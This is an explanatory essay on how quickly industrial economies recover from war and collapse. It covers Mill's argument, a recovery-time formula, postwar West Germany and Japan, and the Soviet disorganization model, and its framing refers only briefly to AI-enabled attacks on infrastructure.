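# How quickly industry recovers after catastrophe, and whether it could recover from AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure

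## What industrial recovery means and how it is timed

Industrial recovery is the process by which an economy regains production lost to a war, natural disaster or other catastrophe. Its speed matters to people preparing for large shocks, including possible AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure, in which artificial intelligence does a substantial share of the work. Most of what economists know about recovery comes from studying wars.

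The English economist John Stuart Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), remarked on "the great rapidity with which countries recover from a state of devastation". He described how an enemy burns a country, destroys or carries off nearly everything movable and ruins the inhabitants, yet a few years later hardly a trace of the damage remains. But some societies never recovered, and the American economist Jack Hirshleifer, in *Disaster and Recovery*, names ancient Crete, the Maya and Rome as examples.

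Mill explained the quick recoveries by pointing out that most capital lasts only a short time. People eat the grain, wear out the tools and repair the workshops, so a country stays wealthy only by constantly replacing what it uses up. The inhabitants would soon have used up and replaced what the enemy destroyed. They lose the use of those goods in the meantime, so they live badly for a few years while working about as hard as they always did. Mill thought this kind of recovery depended above all on the country keeping its people and having enough food to keep them fit for work. They must also keep their skill and knowledge, their land and most of their durable buildings.

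### Output, capacity and capital stock

A bakery's output is the number of loaves it bakes in a year. Its capacity is the number it could bake with its present ovens, bakers and flour. Its capital stock is the value of its ovens, van and building. The same terms apply to an industry or a whole economy, and the three quantities can change in very different ways after a catastrophe.

Output normally sits well below capacity. The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* puts average capacity use in American factories, mines and utilities at 79.5 percent between 1972 and 2024. Manufacturing has passed 90 percent only in wartime. A damaged economy can draw on that slack, and Hirshleifer points to other reserves, such as longer hours, retired people who return to work, and trucks in place of trains. However, the Federal Reserve's definition of capacity assumes that a plant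 has all the inputs it needs, so a bakery that can't bake because it has no flour still counts as having its full capacity.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compiles economic statistics, distinguishes capital stock as a store of wealth, valued at market price, from capital stock as a provider of services in production. On the second measure, a ten-year-old lorry counts for less than a new one, and a scrapped lorry counts for nothing. Recovery depends on these services, so an estimate of war damage in dollars can be badly misleading, because a cheap missing part may be the bottleneck that holds back output while everything else stands idle.

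Mill's explanation is partly out of date. He wrote that most of England's wealth, by value, was less than a year old. The OECD assumes an average life of 15 years for most machinery and 40 years for non-residential buildings. An economy of steady size would then replace about a fifteenth of its machines each year, and would need about 15 years to replace them all at its usual pace. To replace them faster, it must build more machines than usual with fewer machines to build them, or buy them elsewhere.

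### What a catastrophe can take away

A bakery can stop baking for several reasons, and some take far longer to fix than others. Fire can destroy the oven, which is a loss of plant. The miller can stop delivering, perhaps because he no longer trusts the money he is paid in. Economists call it disorganisation when suppliers and buyers stop dealing with each other and output falls although the plant is intact. The one baker who could judge the dough by feel can leave without teaching anyone. Such know-how, which comes from practice and which written instructions do not capture, is called tacit knowledge. Finally, the bakers can die or flee.

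Mill's argument deals with physical plant and assumes that the economic links between producers hold. In Russia after 1917, those links broke down. Hirshleifer reports that industrial production fell to about 20 percent of its prewar level during the civil war, and that the economy declined further after the Bolsheviks won because their government moved against the private and cooperative trade that had kept some industry going. In mid-1921 the New Economic Policy restored money and much private enterprise, and recovery began almost at once. Such a quick recovery would be hard to explain if the main shortage had been machinery.

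In the data, population losses last longest. *The Economics of War and Peace* (2022), a review of two centuries of wars by the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, found that populations were often still visibly smaller 25 years after a war than those of similar countries that had stayed at peace. Besides the deaths, refugees stay away and fewer children are born.

### Back to the old level, or back to trend

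Recovery time here means the years from the loss until output returns to its earlier level. A stricter measure is the time until output returns to its trend, the path it would have followed without the loss. The earlier level is easier to use because it is a known number, but it is lenient because it ignores the growth the country missed. A country that had been growing by 2 percent a year would have produced about 22 percent more after ten years without the catastrophe, so if it takes a decade to regain its old output, it is still far below its trend.

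Nobody can observe how a country would have grown without a war, so that path has to be estimated. An analyst can extend the country's own earlier growth, but the answer then depends on which years the analyst picks. *The economic consequences of war*, by the EBRD economists Chupilkin and Kóczán (2022), instead uses a "synthetic control". It compares each country at war with a weighted average of countries at peace, with weights chosen so that the average resembles the warring country in income per head, population and growth before the war. The gap that opens afterwards is the estimated loss from the war. For wars on a country's own territory, that loss was more than 7 percentage points of income per head in the year after the fighting ended.

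By this measure, the quick recoveries Mill described are a minority. The EBRD studied wars that had cut income per head by at least 5 percent. In 29 percent of cases the country was back on its no-war path within five years, and in almost half it was still below that path after 25 years. Even Japan after 1945, usually cited as a model of fast recovery, took 15 years to return to its no-war path.

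These figures may overstate the recoveries, since income per head can rise partly because the population has fallen. Chupilkin and Kóczán found that populations and capital stocks stayed smaller even where income per head had caught up.

### A formula for recovery time

Both yardsticks reduce to simple arithmetic. Let f be the share of output left after the loss, d the number of years before growth resumes, and g the yearly growth rate after that. Output stands at f for d years and then multiplies by 1 + g every year. It reaches its old level after

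T = d + ln(1/f) / ln(1 + g)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. The fraction counts how many yearly multiplications by 1 + g it takes to climb from f back to 1.

Suppose an economy keeps 40 percent of its output (f = 0.4), loses a year before growth resumes (d = 1), and then grows by 15 percent a year (g = 0.15). Returning to the old level takes ln(1/0.4) / ln(1.15) = 0.916 / 0.140 ≈ 6.6 years of growth, or 7.6 years including the delay.

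The trend is a moving target. If output would otherwise have grown at a rate r, the economy must reach (1 + r) to the power T instead of 1, and solving for T gives

T(trend) = [ln(1/f) + d × ln(1 + g)] / [ln(1 + g) − ln(1 + r)]

With r at 2 percent, the invented economy is back on trend after 8.8 years. The two answers lie close together because 15 percent is so much faster than 2 percent. At lower growth rates they come apart:

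| Yearly growth after the delay | Years to the old level | Years to a 2% trend |
|---|---|---|
| 24.5% | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| 15% | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| 4.5% | 21.8 | 39.7 |
| 2% | 47.3 | never |

The 24.5 and 4.5 percent growth rates come from an International Monetary Fund (IMF) chapter by Balima, Ladreit and colleagues (2026) on six countries that recovered rapidly from conflict. Average growth over their first five years of peace ranged from 4.5 percent a year in Nepal to 24.5 percent in Bosnia and Herzegovina. No economy grows at one rate for decades, so the longer times in the table are illustrations, not forecasts.

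In this calculation, recovery time depends most on the growth rate after the delay. Slowing growth from 15 to 4.5 percent a year adds 14 years to the return to the old level of output. Cutting surviving output from 40 to 20 percent of the old level adds only five years if growth stays at 15 percent, and an extra year of delay adds one year.

The formula takes f, d and g as inputs, and their values depend on what caused the loss. A broken link between suppliers can push f very low and still allow fast growth once trade resumes. Having to replace a machine with a long delivery time mostly lengthens d, while a shortage of skilled people holds down g until new ones are trained. The three are also not independent, since a deep enough loss may well slow the growth that follows.

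The bottom row of the table shows the common outcome after ordinary crises. The IMF's *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (2018) found that growth usually returns to its old rate, without a period of faster growth to close the gap. In the formula, g then equals r, so the denominator for the trend is zero and the economy never catches up. A banking crisis, for example, left a lasting loss of about 10 percent of output. At 2 percent growth, a country regains its old level of output a little over five years after such a loss, but it stays below its old trend.

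Economies grow more slowly after wars than economic theory predicts. When a war destroys machines, each remaining or new machine should earn more because many workers are waiting to use it, so investment should boom. *Macroeconomics of War and Recovery* (Balima, Ladreit and colleagues, 2026) found little support for this prediction in 158 conflicts that ended between 1946 and 2024. People went back to work, but capital and productivity remained weak. In the first five years of lasting peace, economies regained only about half of the output they had lost relative to countries at peace. Firms lacked finance, and investors stayed cautious, with some reason, since fighting resumed within five years in about 40 percent of cases.

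Most of these conflicts were civil wars, whereas Mill had in mind an enemy who does the damage and leaves. The modern evidence is therefore consistent with Mill's account, but it adds the condition that people rebuild quickly when they expect to keep what they build.

### Local and worldwide damage

Hirshleifer distinguishes disasters that strike a community from those that strike a whole society. After a flood or an air raid, the undamaged country around the community sends food, money and workers, and takes in the homeless. Hamburg lost about half its buildings to fire-bombing in 1943 but recovered to 80 percent of its former productivity within months, while the rest of Germany permanently housed some 500,000 of its people. When a whole society breaks down, nobody inside the country can provide this help, so it has to come from abroad.

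Countries rebuilding after a war have usually had outside help. After the war of 1990–91, Kuwait relied heavily on foreign contractors, and by 1994 its oil production and refining capacity were above their prewar levels. The United States spent about 2 percent of its GDP on the Marshall Plan, its aid programme for Europe after 1945. Aid to Bosnia and Rwanda averaged about 20 percent of their GDP a year in the first five years of recovery. In Ukraine, according to the EBRD's *Ukraine maintains macroeconomic stability despite war* (2026), foreign partners cover all of the government's large deficit and have committed more than €110 billion for 2026 and 2027.

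In the EBRD's historical data, differences in the amount of aid explain only 10 percent of the variation in how long countries took to recover. This is weak evidence against the importance of outside help, because the figure covers only countries that recovered fully within 25 years, which leaves out the worst failures. All of those countries could also trade with a working world economy. Even without grants, a country could sell its exports, buy turbines and hire engineers, and aid statistics do not measure the value of that access.

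The rest of the world has stayed largely intact through these wars. *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026), which covers 60 countries over 150 years, estimates that output falls by close to 10 percent at the site of an average war. The IMF estimates that in major conflicts since 1945, neighbours and trading partners lost about 1 percent of output or less, and that these losses faded after a couple of years.

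In a global collapse, meaning the loss of industrial production in all major economies at once, that support disappears and every term in the formula gets worse. Nobody ships in fuel or spare parts to keep f up. The delay lasts until survivors can make the missing equipment themselves, and growth is limited by how many machines their reduced industry can produce after everyone is fed. Recovery times for damaged countries in an intact world are therefore closer to a lower limit for recovery from global collapse than to a forecast.

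Hirshleifer's *Economic Recovery* (1965), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the military, concluded that the historical record gave no grounds for pessimism about eventual recovery, even from a nuclear war. In a 1987 passage that opens the Fraser Institute's *Can Economies Recover Quickly from Disaster?* (2023), Hirshleifer still found "extraordinary resiliency" in the record but granted that nobody can prove that an unprecedented catastrophe would not cause social breakdown. For worldwide damage, this caveat matters more than his optimism, because no industrial economy has ever had to rebuild while all the others were down.

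## Rebuilding plant after war: West Germany and Japan

In early 1946, German industry was producing barely a fifth of its pre-war output, and Japan's mines and factories produced a little over a quarter of theirs that year. Many observers expected both countries to stay poor for a long time, and the American military government in Germany forecast in 1947 that repairing the damaged homes in its area would take about thirty years. Instead, both economies grew so quickly that people spoke of miracles, and economists still cite them as evidence that industry recovers fast from heavy damage. But most of the machines in both countries had survived the war, so the recoveries are a poor test of how fast an economy can replace its plant. They are better evidence of how output can collapse even when most plant survives.

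### What the bombs destroyed

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey employed more than 1,000 people to measure the effects of the air war in Germany. *The Audit of Defeat* (Vonyó, 2018) combines the Survey's findings with later estimates. Bombing and ground fighting destroyed 17.4 percent of the capital stock of West German industry but substantially damaged only 6.5 percent of its machinery and equipment, which suggests that the buildings suffered more than the machines inside them.

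Factories were numerous, scattered and often hard to recognise from the air, and most industries were never prime targets. Until 1943 the bombing reduced Germany's munitions output by no more than 5 percent. Hitler's order in March 1945 to demolish all fixed industrial plant could have done more harm than the bombing, but his armaments minister, Albert Speer, sabotaged it with the help of factory owners.

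The Allies then removed less than they had planned. In March 1946 they capped German industrial output at about 50 to 55 percent of the 1938 level and marked some 1,800 West German plants for dismantling. They shortened the list in 1947 and again in 1949, and did not finish dismantling even the plants that remained on it. Reparations and restitution affected about 4 percent of West German industrial capital. West Germany lost almost another 3 percent because owners who expected their plants to be dismantled stopped repairing them.

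Germany had also built a great deal of new plant before and during the war. *Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s* (Eichengreen and Ritschl, 2008) reports that West German industrial capacity was more than a third above its 1936 level in mid-1944, and still 13 percent above it in 1948, after the losses. Germany had 1.3 million machine tools in 1938 and 2.1 million in 1943. Most metalworking factories ran only one shift a day, so a factory that lost some of its machines could run the others for longer.

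Some industries did lose most of their plant. Precision attacks in the last year of the war destroyed much of the synthetic materials and petroleum industries, which had to rebuild. The Allies dismantled almost all the machinery for making aircraft.

### Coal that could not leave the Ruhr

German factories depended on coal from the Ruhr, a mining district in the west of the country. In the second half of 1944 Allied bombers concentrated on railways and waterways, and by mid-October no coal was moving south from the Ruhr along the Rhine. The district's coal output fell from 10.4 million tons in August 1944 to 4.8 million tons in February 1945. Over the same months, stocks of coal and coke at the mines grew fivefold because too few trains and barges could reach them. Factories elsewhere ran out of fuel. Eichengreen and Ritschl estimate that output in the future West Germany fell by two thirds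 between mid-1944 and mid-1945, far more than the damage to factories can explain.

The bombers hit bridges, junctions and other key points and left most of the track alone, so the damage was easy to inflict and fairly quick to repair. By the summer of 1946 the British and American military governments had restored all the railways and bridges in their zones. The trains took longer. At the end of the war 39 percent of locomotives and 31 percent of goods wagons were out of use.

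The shortage of trains caused a second collapse in industrial output. By the last quarter of 1946, industry in the British and American zones had climbed to nearly 40 percent of its 1936 output. On 20 December frost closed the waterways, so all freight had to go by rail. Ruhr miners raised their daily output by 24 percent between October and March, but most of the extra coal stayed at the mines, where stocks rose from 318,000 to 1.2 million tons while factories shut for lack of fuel. Industry did not regain the 40 percent mark until the third quarter of 1947.

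The military governments then gave priority to railway equipment. By November 1947 Germany had as many working locomotives as before the war, and by February 1948 the Ruhr had cleared almost all of its stockpile. *The Audit of Defeat* therefore identifies transport as the main bottleneck that winter, although mining was in poor shape too. In 1946 Ruhr miners, working with worn-out machinery and many unskilled recruits, produced barely half as much coal per shift as they had ten years earlier. In the recovery-time formula, the shortage of trains added most of a year to the delay before growth resumed.

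### Full warehouses and worthless money

Normal trade did not resume even after the railways were working, because few people wanted to sell. The Nazi government had paid for the war partly by printing money, and cash in circulation had grown from less than 6 billion marks in 1932 to 73 billion in 1945. To prevent hyperinflation, the Allies kept the wartime controls on prices and wages. Sellers had to accept low official prices in a currency that bought little, so many preferred to keep their goods. By the end of 1947 many firms held enough materials to keep producing for a year, although economists had feared they would run out.

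Firms bartered instead. By early 1948 barter made up more than half of all deals between industrial companies, and large firms had to maintain complicated networks of exchange partners. Industrial workers typically spent four or five days of the six-day week in the factory and the rest searching for food, because money wages alone would not feed a family.

In June 1948 the western Allies introduced a new currency, and price controls began to ease. Firms could now sell for money worth having, so they had a reason to produce. But some of the revival was a rebound from a slump that the reform itself had caused. Firms knew a new currency was coming, so in the first half of 1948 they bought up materials cheaply and held back their own goods to sell later for better money. Comparing output or sales just before and just after June therefore exaggerates the reform's effect.

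Eichengreen and Ritschl reject the popular account that credits the market reforms of 1948 with West Germany's growth over the whole following decade. The economy was still tightly regulated in the 1950s, and many of its rules dated from the early years of Nazi rule or earlier. The reforms convincingly explain why firms emptied their warehouses in 1948, but they explain growth of almost 8 percent a year from 1950 to 1959 much less well.

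### Japan's missing raw materials

Japan lost somewhat more plant than West Germany. Tetsuji Okazaki's *Recovery and Transition of the Japanese Economy after World War II* (2026) puts the loss at around 25 percent of production equipment. *Japan's Postwar Economy*, a study from the late 1950s, puts it at 30 percent of industrial capacity and 80 percent of shipping. As in Germany, wartime investment had made up for most of the loss, and Okazaki finds that capacity was still close to its 1934–36 level.

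The main shortage in Japan's factories was materials. Japan had to import most of its industrial raw materials, and in fiscal 1946 its imports, adjusted for inflation, were only 13.1 percent of the pre-war level. Coal was one of the few resources it had at home, but monthly output fell from 3.6 million tons in early 1945 to 0.59 million tons in October. The mines had relied heavily on workers from Korea and other countries, who often worked under harsh conditions, and most of them left when the war ended.

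In *Contemporary Economic History of Japan* (2004), the historian Haruhito Takeda gives output in 1946 (1934–36 average = 100) and the year each industry passed its pre-war level. The growth rates in the last column are calculated from these figures.

| Industry | Output in 1946 (1934–36 = 100) | Year it passed the pre-war level | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining and manufacturing | 27.8 | 1951 | 29% |
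| Iron and steel | 22.3 | 1950 | 46% |
| Machinery | 50.5 | 1949 | 26% |
| Textiles | 13 | 1956 | 23% |

The output index for mining and manufacturing as a whole rose from 27.8 in 1946 to more than 100 in 1951. Reaching 100 required output to grow about 3.6-fold, or about 29 percent a year, so the true average was slightly higher.

The recovery date is less certain than it appears in the table. Takeda also gives a second index, in which industrial output in 1950 was only 58 percent of what it had been in 1935. At a similar growth rate, output would have returned to its 1935 level in 1952 or 1953. It would still have been far below its wartime peak, since output on this index was more than a third higher in 1940 than in 1935.

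Textiles took longest to recover, and it was one of the industries that had lost much of its machinery. The Japanese authorities had scrapped two thirds of the cotton spindles during the war, and bombing then destroyed about 20 percent of spinning capacity. The industry also needed imported cotton. Iron and steel also started from a low point but grew twice as fast, helped by a government policy that gave it priority.

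### Coal and steel first

Japan's coal mines were short of steel and its steel mills were short of coal, so each industry held back the other. A government advisory committee under the economist Hiromi Arisawa proposed a solution, and the resulting "priority production" policy began in January 1947. The government sent imported heavy oil to the steel mills, sent the steel to the mines, and sent the extra coal back to the mills to make more steel. This cycle grows only if each ton of steel sent to the mines yields enough extra coal to make more than a ton of steel. Otherwise, output falls once the oil imports stop.

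Japanese officials drew up quarterly plans that allocated steel, timber and cement to the mines, and a new public bank lent to industries the government considered essential. The bank provided 71 percent of the coal industry's loans and 88 percent of the electricity industry's. It raised funds by selling bonds to the central bank, which in effect printed money to buy them. That fed inflation, and retail prices rose 79-fold between 1945 and 1949.

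Production started to recover in 1947, but it is unclear how much the policy contributed, since coal output per worker had already been rising since mid-1946. The policy also weakened the mines' incentive to be efficient. At first the government paid each mine a price that covered its own costs, so a mine gained nothing by cutting them. Later it paid the average cost of a regional group of mines, which put pressure on the highest-cost mines but little on the lowest-cost ones.

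Okazaki tested this with records from 179 mines between 1946 and 1951, comparing mines whose output per worker was above the median in 1946 with the rest. Output per worker in the better mines stagnated until 1948, while the weaker mines improved. In 1949 the government abolished price and distribution controls, and the better mines began to improve too. Part of the early stagnation may be a statistical effect, because mines that happened to have a good year in 1946 would tend to fall back towards the average anyway. That effect can't easily explain why the same mines improved from 1949.

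The end of controls was part of a package that the American adviser Joseph Dodge imposed in 1949, which also included a budget surplus, a halt to new loans from the public bank and a fixed exchange rate of 360 yen to the dollar. Bankruptcies and unemployment followed. After the Korean War broke out in June 1950, the United States began buying trucks, repairs, cloth and weapons in Japan. These purchases brought in 592 million dollars in 1951, about twice the country's trade deficit that year. Because the Americans paid in dollars, Japan could buy the foreign raw materials whose shortage had limited its production since 1945.

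### Why growth stayed fast

By 1950 West German trains were running and the currency was sound, but rapid growth continued for another decade. In 1969 the Hungarian economist Ferenc Jánossy offered one explanation, known as the reconstruction thesis. In his view an economy's long-run output depends on the skills of its workforce. War destroys machines faster than it destroys skills, so afterwards skilled workers lack equipment, and every new machine adds a great deal to output. Growth stays high until the capital stock catches up with the skills, and then returns to normal.

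In *Post-war reconstruction and the Golden Age of economic growth* (2008), Vonyó tested rival theories using several decades of data on western economies. In the core industrial countries, post-war reconstruction explained most of the speed of growth in the 1950s and 1960s and most of the differences in growth between countries. Growth slowed once reconstruction was complete.

The mechanism is harder to defend for West Germany, because its workers were not short of machines. Eichengreen and Ritschl check it with a standard piece of arithmetic that divides growth between its sources:

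growth of output = growth of productivity + ⅓ × growth of capital + ⅔ × growth of labour

The weights are the shares of capital and labour in national income. Productivity here means output for a given amount of capital and labour together, and economists calculate its growth as the output growth that capital and labour don't account for. In the 1950s the West German capital stock grew by about 6 percent a year, which accounts for 2 of the almost 8 percentage points of yearly output growth. Capital therefore grew more slowly than output. If growth had come only from giving each worker more machines, capital per worker would have had to grow three times as fast as output per worker.

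They conclude that productivity collapsed at the end of the war and then rebounded. It fell by 69 percent between 1944 and 1946, compared with 12 percent in Britain, because the bombing had broken the supply chain, above all for coal. From 1946 to 1950 it grew by 15 to 20 percent a year. In 1950 it was still 30 to 40 percent below its 1941 level, which left plenty of room for fast growth in the next decade. They also tested a rival explanation, the movement of workers from small farms into industry, and found that it added at most about 0.7 percentage points a year.

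However, this account counts idle machines as capital, so an economy full of idle factories appears to have low productivity. The calculation can show how severe the disruption was, but it can't identify what kept productivity down after the coal was moving again.

Vonyó argues that the workers were in the wrong places. West Germany's population grew from under 40 million in 1939 to almost 48 million in 1950, mainly because Eastern European countries expelled millions of ethnic Germans after the war. But bombing had destroyed much of the housing in the industrial cities. Close to 9 million people had fled the cities for the countryside by the end of the war, and the expelled Germans settled there too. Hamburg had fewer residents in 1950 than in 1939, while the population of rural Schleswig-Holstein had grown by more than 60 percent. Villages had high unemployment while city factories could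 not find enough workers.

Vonyó's *The bombing of Germany* (2012) compares West German regions between 1939 and 1950 and finds that urban industry lacked the workers to use all its capacity until the cities had rebuilt their housing. His *The Wartime Origins of the Wirtschaftswunder* (2014) adds a second cause, the division of Germany, which separated factories from their old suppliers and customers and left the West with too much capacity in some industries and too little in others. He estimates that the productivity gap took a decade to close after 1945.

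Vonyó's argument does not contradict Jánossy's forecast, but it changes the advice that follows from it. If skilled workers had lacked machines, the government should have built machines, but if there were too few workers for the machines, it should have built flats near the factories. According to Bocconi University, where he taught, Vonyó sees rebuilding urban housing and resettling refugees in the industrial regions as the government's biggest contribution to the recovery. His explanation also fits well with Eichengreen and Ritschl's figures, since a factory without workers would show up in their data as one with low productivity.

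### Did Marshall aid matter?

Vonyó considers the Marshall Plan insignificant for German growth and points out that the investments it financed went to declining industries. The timing also counts against a large role, because Congress passed the plan in 1948, when the railways were already working again.

A VoxEU column on the economics of the war argues that the Marshall Plan's conditions mattered more than its money. To get dollars for scarce raw materials, governments had to open up trade and lift wartime controls. The plan also gave France and the Benelux countries enough compensation to accept a revival of German industry, which Allied policy had held back until 1947. Okazaki cites other recent studies that found the aid itself had effects, through better infrastructure, imports of modern machinery, and the transfer of technology.

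Earlier aid probably helped West Germany more than the Marshall Plan did. In the first three years of the occupation, Britain and the United States spent 1.5 billion dollars on food imports for their zones, nearly as much as the western zones later received in Marshall deliveries. The occupying powers paid for two thirds of all West German imports between 1945 and 1948. West Germany's exports in 1947 were only about 5 percent of Germany's exports in 1936, so it could not have bought this food itself. The food did little to rebuild factories directly, but without it many more workers would have been too hungry to work.

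### Bombed cities and their populations

Each country recovered only once, so economists have compared cities within the same country, which suffered very different amounts of damage. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) covers 303 Japanese cities. Bombing had destroyed almost half of all buildings in the 66 cities that the Allies targeted, and about 80 percent of the cities in the sample escaped almost untouched.

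They measured each city's share of the national population, and asked how much of a wartime loss was left years later. Their equation relates a city's growth after the war to its growth during the war:

growth from 1947 to 1960 = (ρ − 1) × growth from 1940 to 1947 + other factors

Here ρ (rho) is the fraction of the wartime shock that persists. If losses are permanent, ρ is 1 and the coefficient in brackets is zero. If cities recover fully, ρ is 0 and the coefficient is −1. Cities also grow and shrink for reasons unrelated to war, so the estimate uses only the part of wartime growth predicted by deaths and destroyed buildings per resident.

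The estimated coefficient was −1.05, meaning that the typical city had regained its old relative size by 1960. Accounting for how fast each city had been growing before the war changed the estimate to −0.76, so about a quarter of the loss remained in 1960. By 1965 the loss had disappeared on this measure too. Government reconstruction money made little difference, partly because much of it went to rural areas that had suffered less.

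Most of the missing residents had fled rather than died, so some of this recovery was people going home. The recovery of Hiroshima and Nagasaki is harder to explain that way, because the atomic bombs immediately killed about 21 percent of Hiroshima's people and 8.5 percent of Nagasaki's. Both cities still returned to their pre-war growth trends, though Hiroshima took somewhat longer.

Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm (2004) applied the same approach to 81 West German and 22 East German cities. Bombing had a significant but temporary effect on the West German cities, while the East German cities did not return to their earlier growth paths. The same air forces had bombed both halves of the country, so the difference probably comes from what happened afterwards. The Soviet Union removed far more machinery from its zone than the western Allies did from theirs, the new border cut factories off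 from suppliers and customers, skilled workers left for the West, and a planned economy replaced the market. Comparing cities can't show how much each of these contributed.

MIT lecture notes list *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* (2011), by Edward Miguel and Gérard Roland, among the studies that replicated the Japanese finding.

A city's pre-war trend may be a bad guide to its later growth, for example if the city depended on coal and the coal industry declined. *Mean Reversion of the German City System After WWII* (Nguyen, 2019), a preliminary draft, instead compared 52 West German cities with synthetic controls built from American cities, and found lasting effects of the war on most of the German cities. However, the great majority of these ended up larger than their American counterparts, which is odd if bombing was the cause. West Germany took in millions of refugees and America's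 older industrial cities had troubles of their own, so the results may reflect those differences instead.

A more basic limit of all the city studies is that they measure how people were distributed within a country, so a city could regain its full share of a population that was poorer than before. The studies are good evidence that people return to a good location after its buildings are destroyed, but they don't show how long a country takes to regain its output if every city has lost its buildings.

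### Peace and an intact United States

Reconstruction in both countries began after the attacks had stopped. In Japan the heaviest bombing came in the last five months of the war. Once the war was over, nobody destroyed repaired bridges again, and a firm that bought a new machine could expect to keep it, at least after the threat of dismantling had passed. In the autumn and winter of 1944–45, by contrast, German railways kept deteriorating as the bombers returned. The quick repairs of 1945 and 1946 are therefore weak evidence about recovery from continuing attacks.

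The United States had also come through the war with its industry intact and much enlarged. It fed both occupied populations, and in 1946 and 1947 American coal made up part of the shortfall from the Ruhr. *Japan's Postwar Economy* counts 2 billion dollars of direct American aid to Japan and another 4 billion of military purchases after 1950. American firms also sold Japanese companies patents, equipment and training. Even Japan's own coal and steel programme had needed imported oil to start. World trade grew by 77 percent in volume between 1948 and 1957, so Japan and West Germany could expand their exports without taking markets from other countries.

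## When suppliers stop working together: the Soviet collapse

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, almost all of its factories, power stations and railways were intact. Its economy then shrank far more than economies usually do in a war. The economist Vladimir Popov, in *Internationalization of the Russian Economy*, estimates that by 1998 Russia's GDP had fallen to 53 percent of its 1989 level and investment to 21 percent. Employment was still at 84 percent, so most people kept their jobs but produced much less.

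Industry fell further than the rest of the economy. In *Structural Change and Output Decline in Transition Economies*, Duchene combined about 300 measures of physical production for each country and found that by 1995 Russian industry was producing 49 percent of its 1990 output and Ukrainian industry 33 percent. Industries close to raw materials held up best. Russia's power industry was producing 81 percent of its 1990 output and its fuel industry 68 percent, but machine-building had fallen to 32 percent and light industry, which makes clothes and similar goods, to 17 percent. In Ukraine, machine-building had fallen to 16 percent and light industry to 13 percent.

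Idle German and Japanese factories restarted within a few years once they had coal, raw materials and sound money. The former Soviet republics took much longer to recover, and Ukraine has never regained its Soviet-era output. Economists disagree about why output fell, and even about how much it really fell.

### One supplier for each part

Soviet planners told each firm what to make, where to get its inputs and where to send its products. They often had one firm make the country's entire supply of an item. *Economic (Dis)Integration Matters* (Linn, 2004) reports that 34 of 65 types of farm equipment each came from one firm. In a market economy, a lone producer's high profits attract competitors, but under planning nobody could set up a rival factory.

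Many firms had only one supplier for a part, or knew of only one. Ickes's *Lecture Note on Disorganization* (2003) tells of a factory director in Voronezh, Russia, who spent months searching the whole country for a supplier before hearing at a party that there was one across the street.

After the break-up, nobody gave the delivery orders any more. The system firms had used to pay each other stopped working, the republics introduced their own currencies, and sellers across the new borders wanted dollars or another widely accepted currency. A factory in Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, had made hay balers for the entire Soviet Union. It needed a compressor part that only two firms made, one in Estonia and one in Russia. The factory had no dollars or similar currency to pay the Estonian firm, so it immediately lost about half its production. The Russian firm accepted barter for a while but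 couldn't make up the difference, and the factory's production collapsed.

### Why one defection can stop a chain

*Disorganization*, by the economists Olivier Blanchard and Michael Kremer (1997), models what happens to such a system when the planner disappears. Suppose a coat passes through five producers: a spinning mill, a weaver, a dyer, a cutter and a tailor. The mill buys wool from a farm, and the tailor supplies the finished coat to a shop, which sells it for 100 roubles. Each firm knows only the partners the planner gave it, and half-finished goods are worthless to anyone else. No court enforces contracts, so each firm has to do its work first and agree on a price afterwards. Buyer and seller then split the value evenly. The example ignores wages and other costs.

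The prices can be worked out backwards from the last sale. The shop will get 100 roubles for the coat, so the tailor gets half of that, or 50. The cutter gets half of the tailor's price, or 25, and the dyer gets 12.50, the weaver 6.25 and the spinning mill 3.13. With n producers in the chain, the first one receives (1/2)^n of the final value, which is 1/32 here because n is 5.

The mill therefore can't pay the farm more than 3.13 roubles for wool that ends up in a 100-rouble coat. If a trader offers 4 roubles for the wool to stuff mattresses, the farm sells to the trader. All five producers then stop, although nothing is wrong with their machines, and the economy loses 100 roubles of output to gain 4. Longer chains break more easily. With two producers, the farm would sell elsewhere only for more than 25 roubles, but with ten, 10 kopecks would be enough.

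Under planning, the farm could not have left, because the state would have forced it to deliver. In the model, output collapses when suppliers get better offers and the state can no longer force them to deliver. Blanchard and Kremer suggest that this may be why Soviet output was falling before the official reforms began.

If all the firms could sign an enforceable contract in advance, they could give the farm a larger share of the 100 roubles, and production would continue unless someone offered more than 100 for the wool. Western firms have such contracts, and they usually have other suppliers, enough cash to pay on delivery, and partners they want to keep for years. Firms in the former Soviet Union had much less of this. Courts were weak, many firms were close to bankruptcy, and managers could not count on their partners surviving. Merging the whole chain into one company was also difficult,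 because the last owner to sell could hold out for a very high price.

Blanchard and Kremer also apply the idea to a firm's key workers, who must decide whether to leave before they know what the others will do. Suppose a firm produces 1 unit per worker if they all stay, but only 0.2 if it has to replace even one of them. Each worker has an outside offer worth between 0 and 1.01, so only about one in a hundred has an offer better than staying in a complete team. Expected output per worker is 0.92 with two key workers, but only 0.21 with three. Workers who fear that a colleague will leave are more willing to accept a mediocre offer themselves, which gives the others more reason to fear the same. A firm can therefore fail just because its workers or suppliers expect it to.

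### Did complicated goods fall furthest?

If this account is right, output should have fallen most for goods that need many different inputs. Blanchard and Kremer tested this on 159 goods in nine countries, seven of them former Soviet republics, mostly between 1992 and 1994. They measured how complex each good was with the formula

complexity = 1 − (the sum of the squares of each input's share)

A good made from a single input scores 0, and one made from ten inputs in equal shares scores 0.9. Oil refining scored 0.24, bread 0.34 and medical equipment 0.94.

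Output had fallen by 46 percent on average, and by more for complex goods. A good that was one standard deviation more complex, a typical gap between two goods, lost a further 5 to 8 percentage points. This drops to about 3 points after adjusting for durable goods, such as machines, doing worse in any recession. Complexity therefore explains only a small part of the average fall in this test. The true effect may be larger, because the measure is crude (logging scores as more complex than railway equipment) and random measurement errors usually make effects look too small.

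*Extending the economics of disorganization* (2001) repeats the test for Ukraine and Kazakhstan, and again links longer and more complex domestic supply chains to larger falls in output. When the analysis includes foreign trade, however, the significant factor is the complexity of trade with countries outside the Commonwealth of Independent States, an association of most former Soviet republics. The paper concludes that the end of the socialist trading bloc and the need to pay in hard currency mattered at least as much as broken domestic supply chains.

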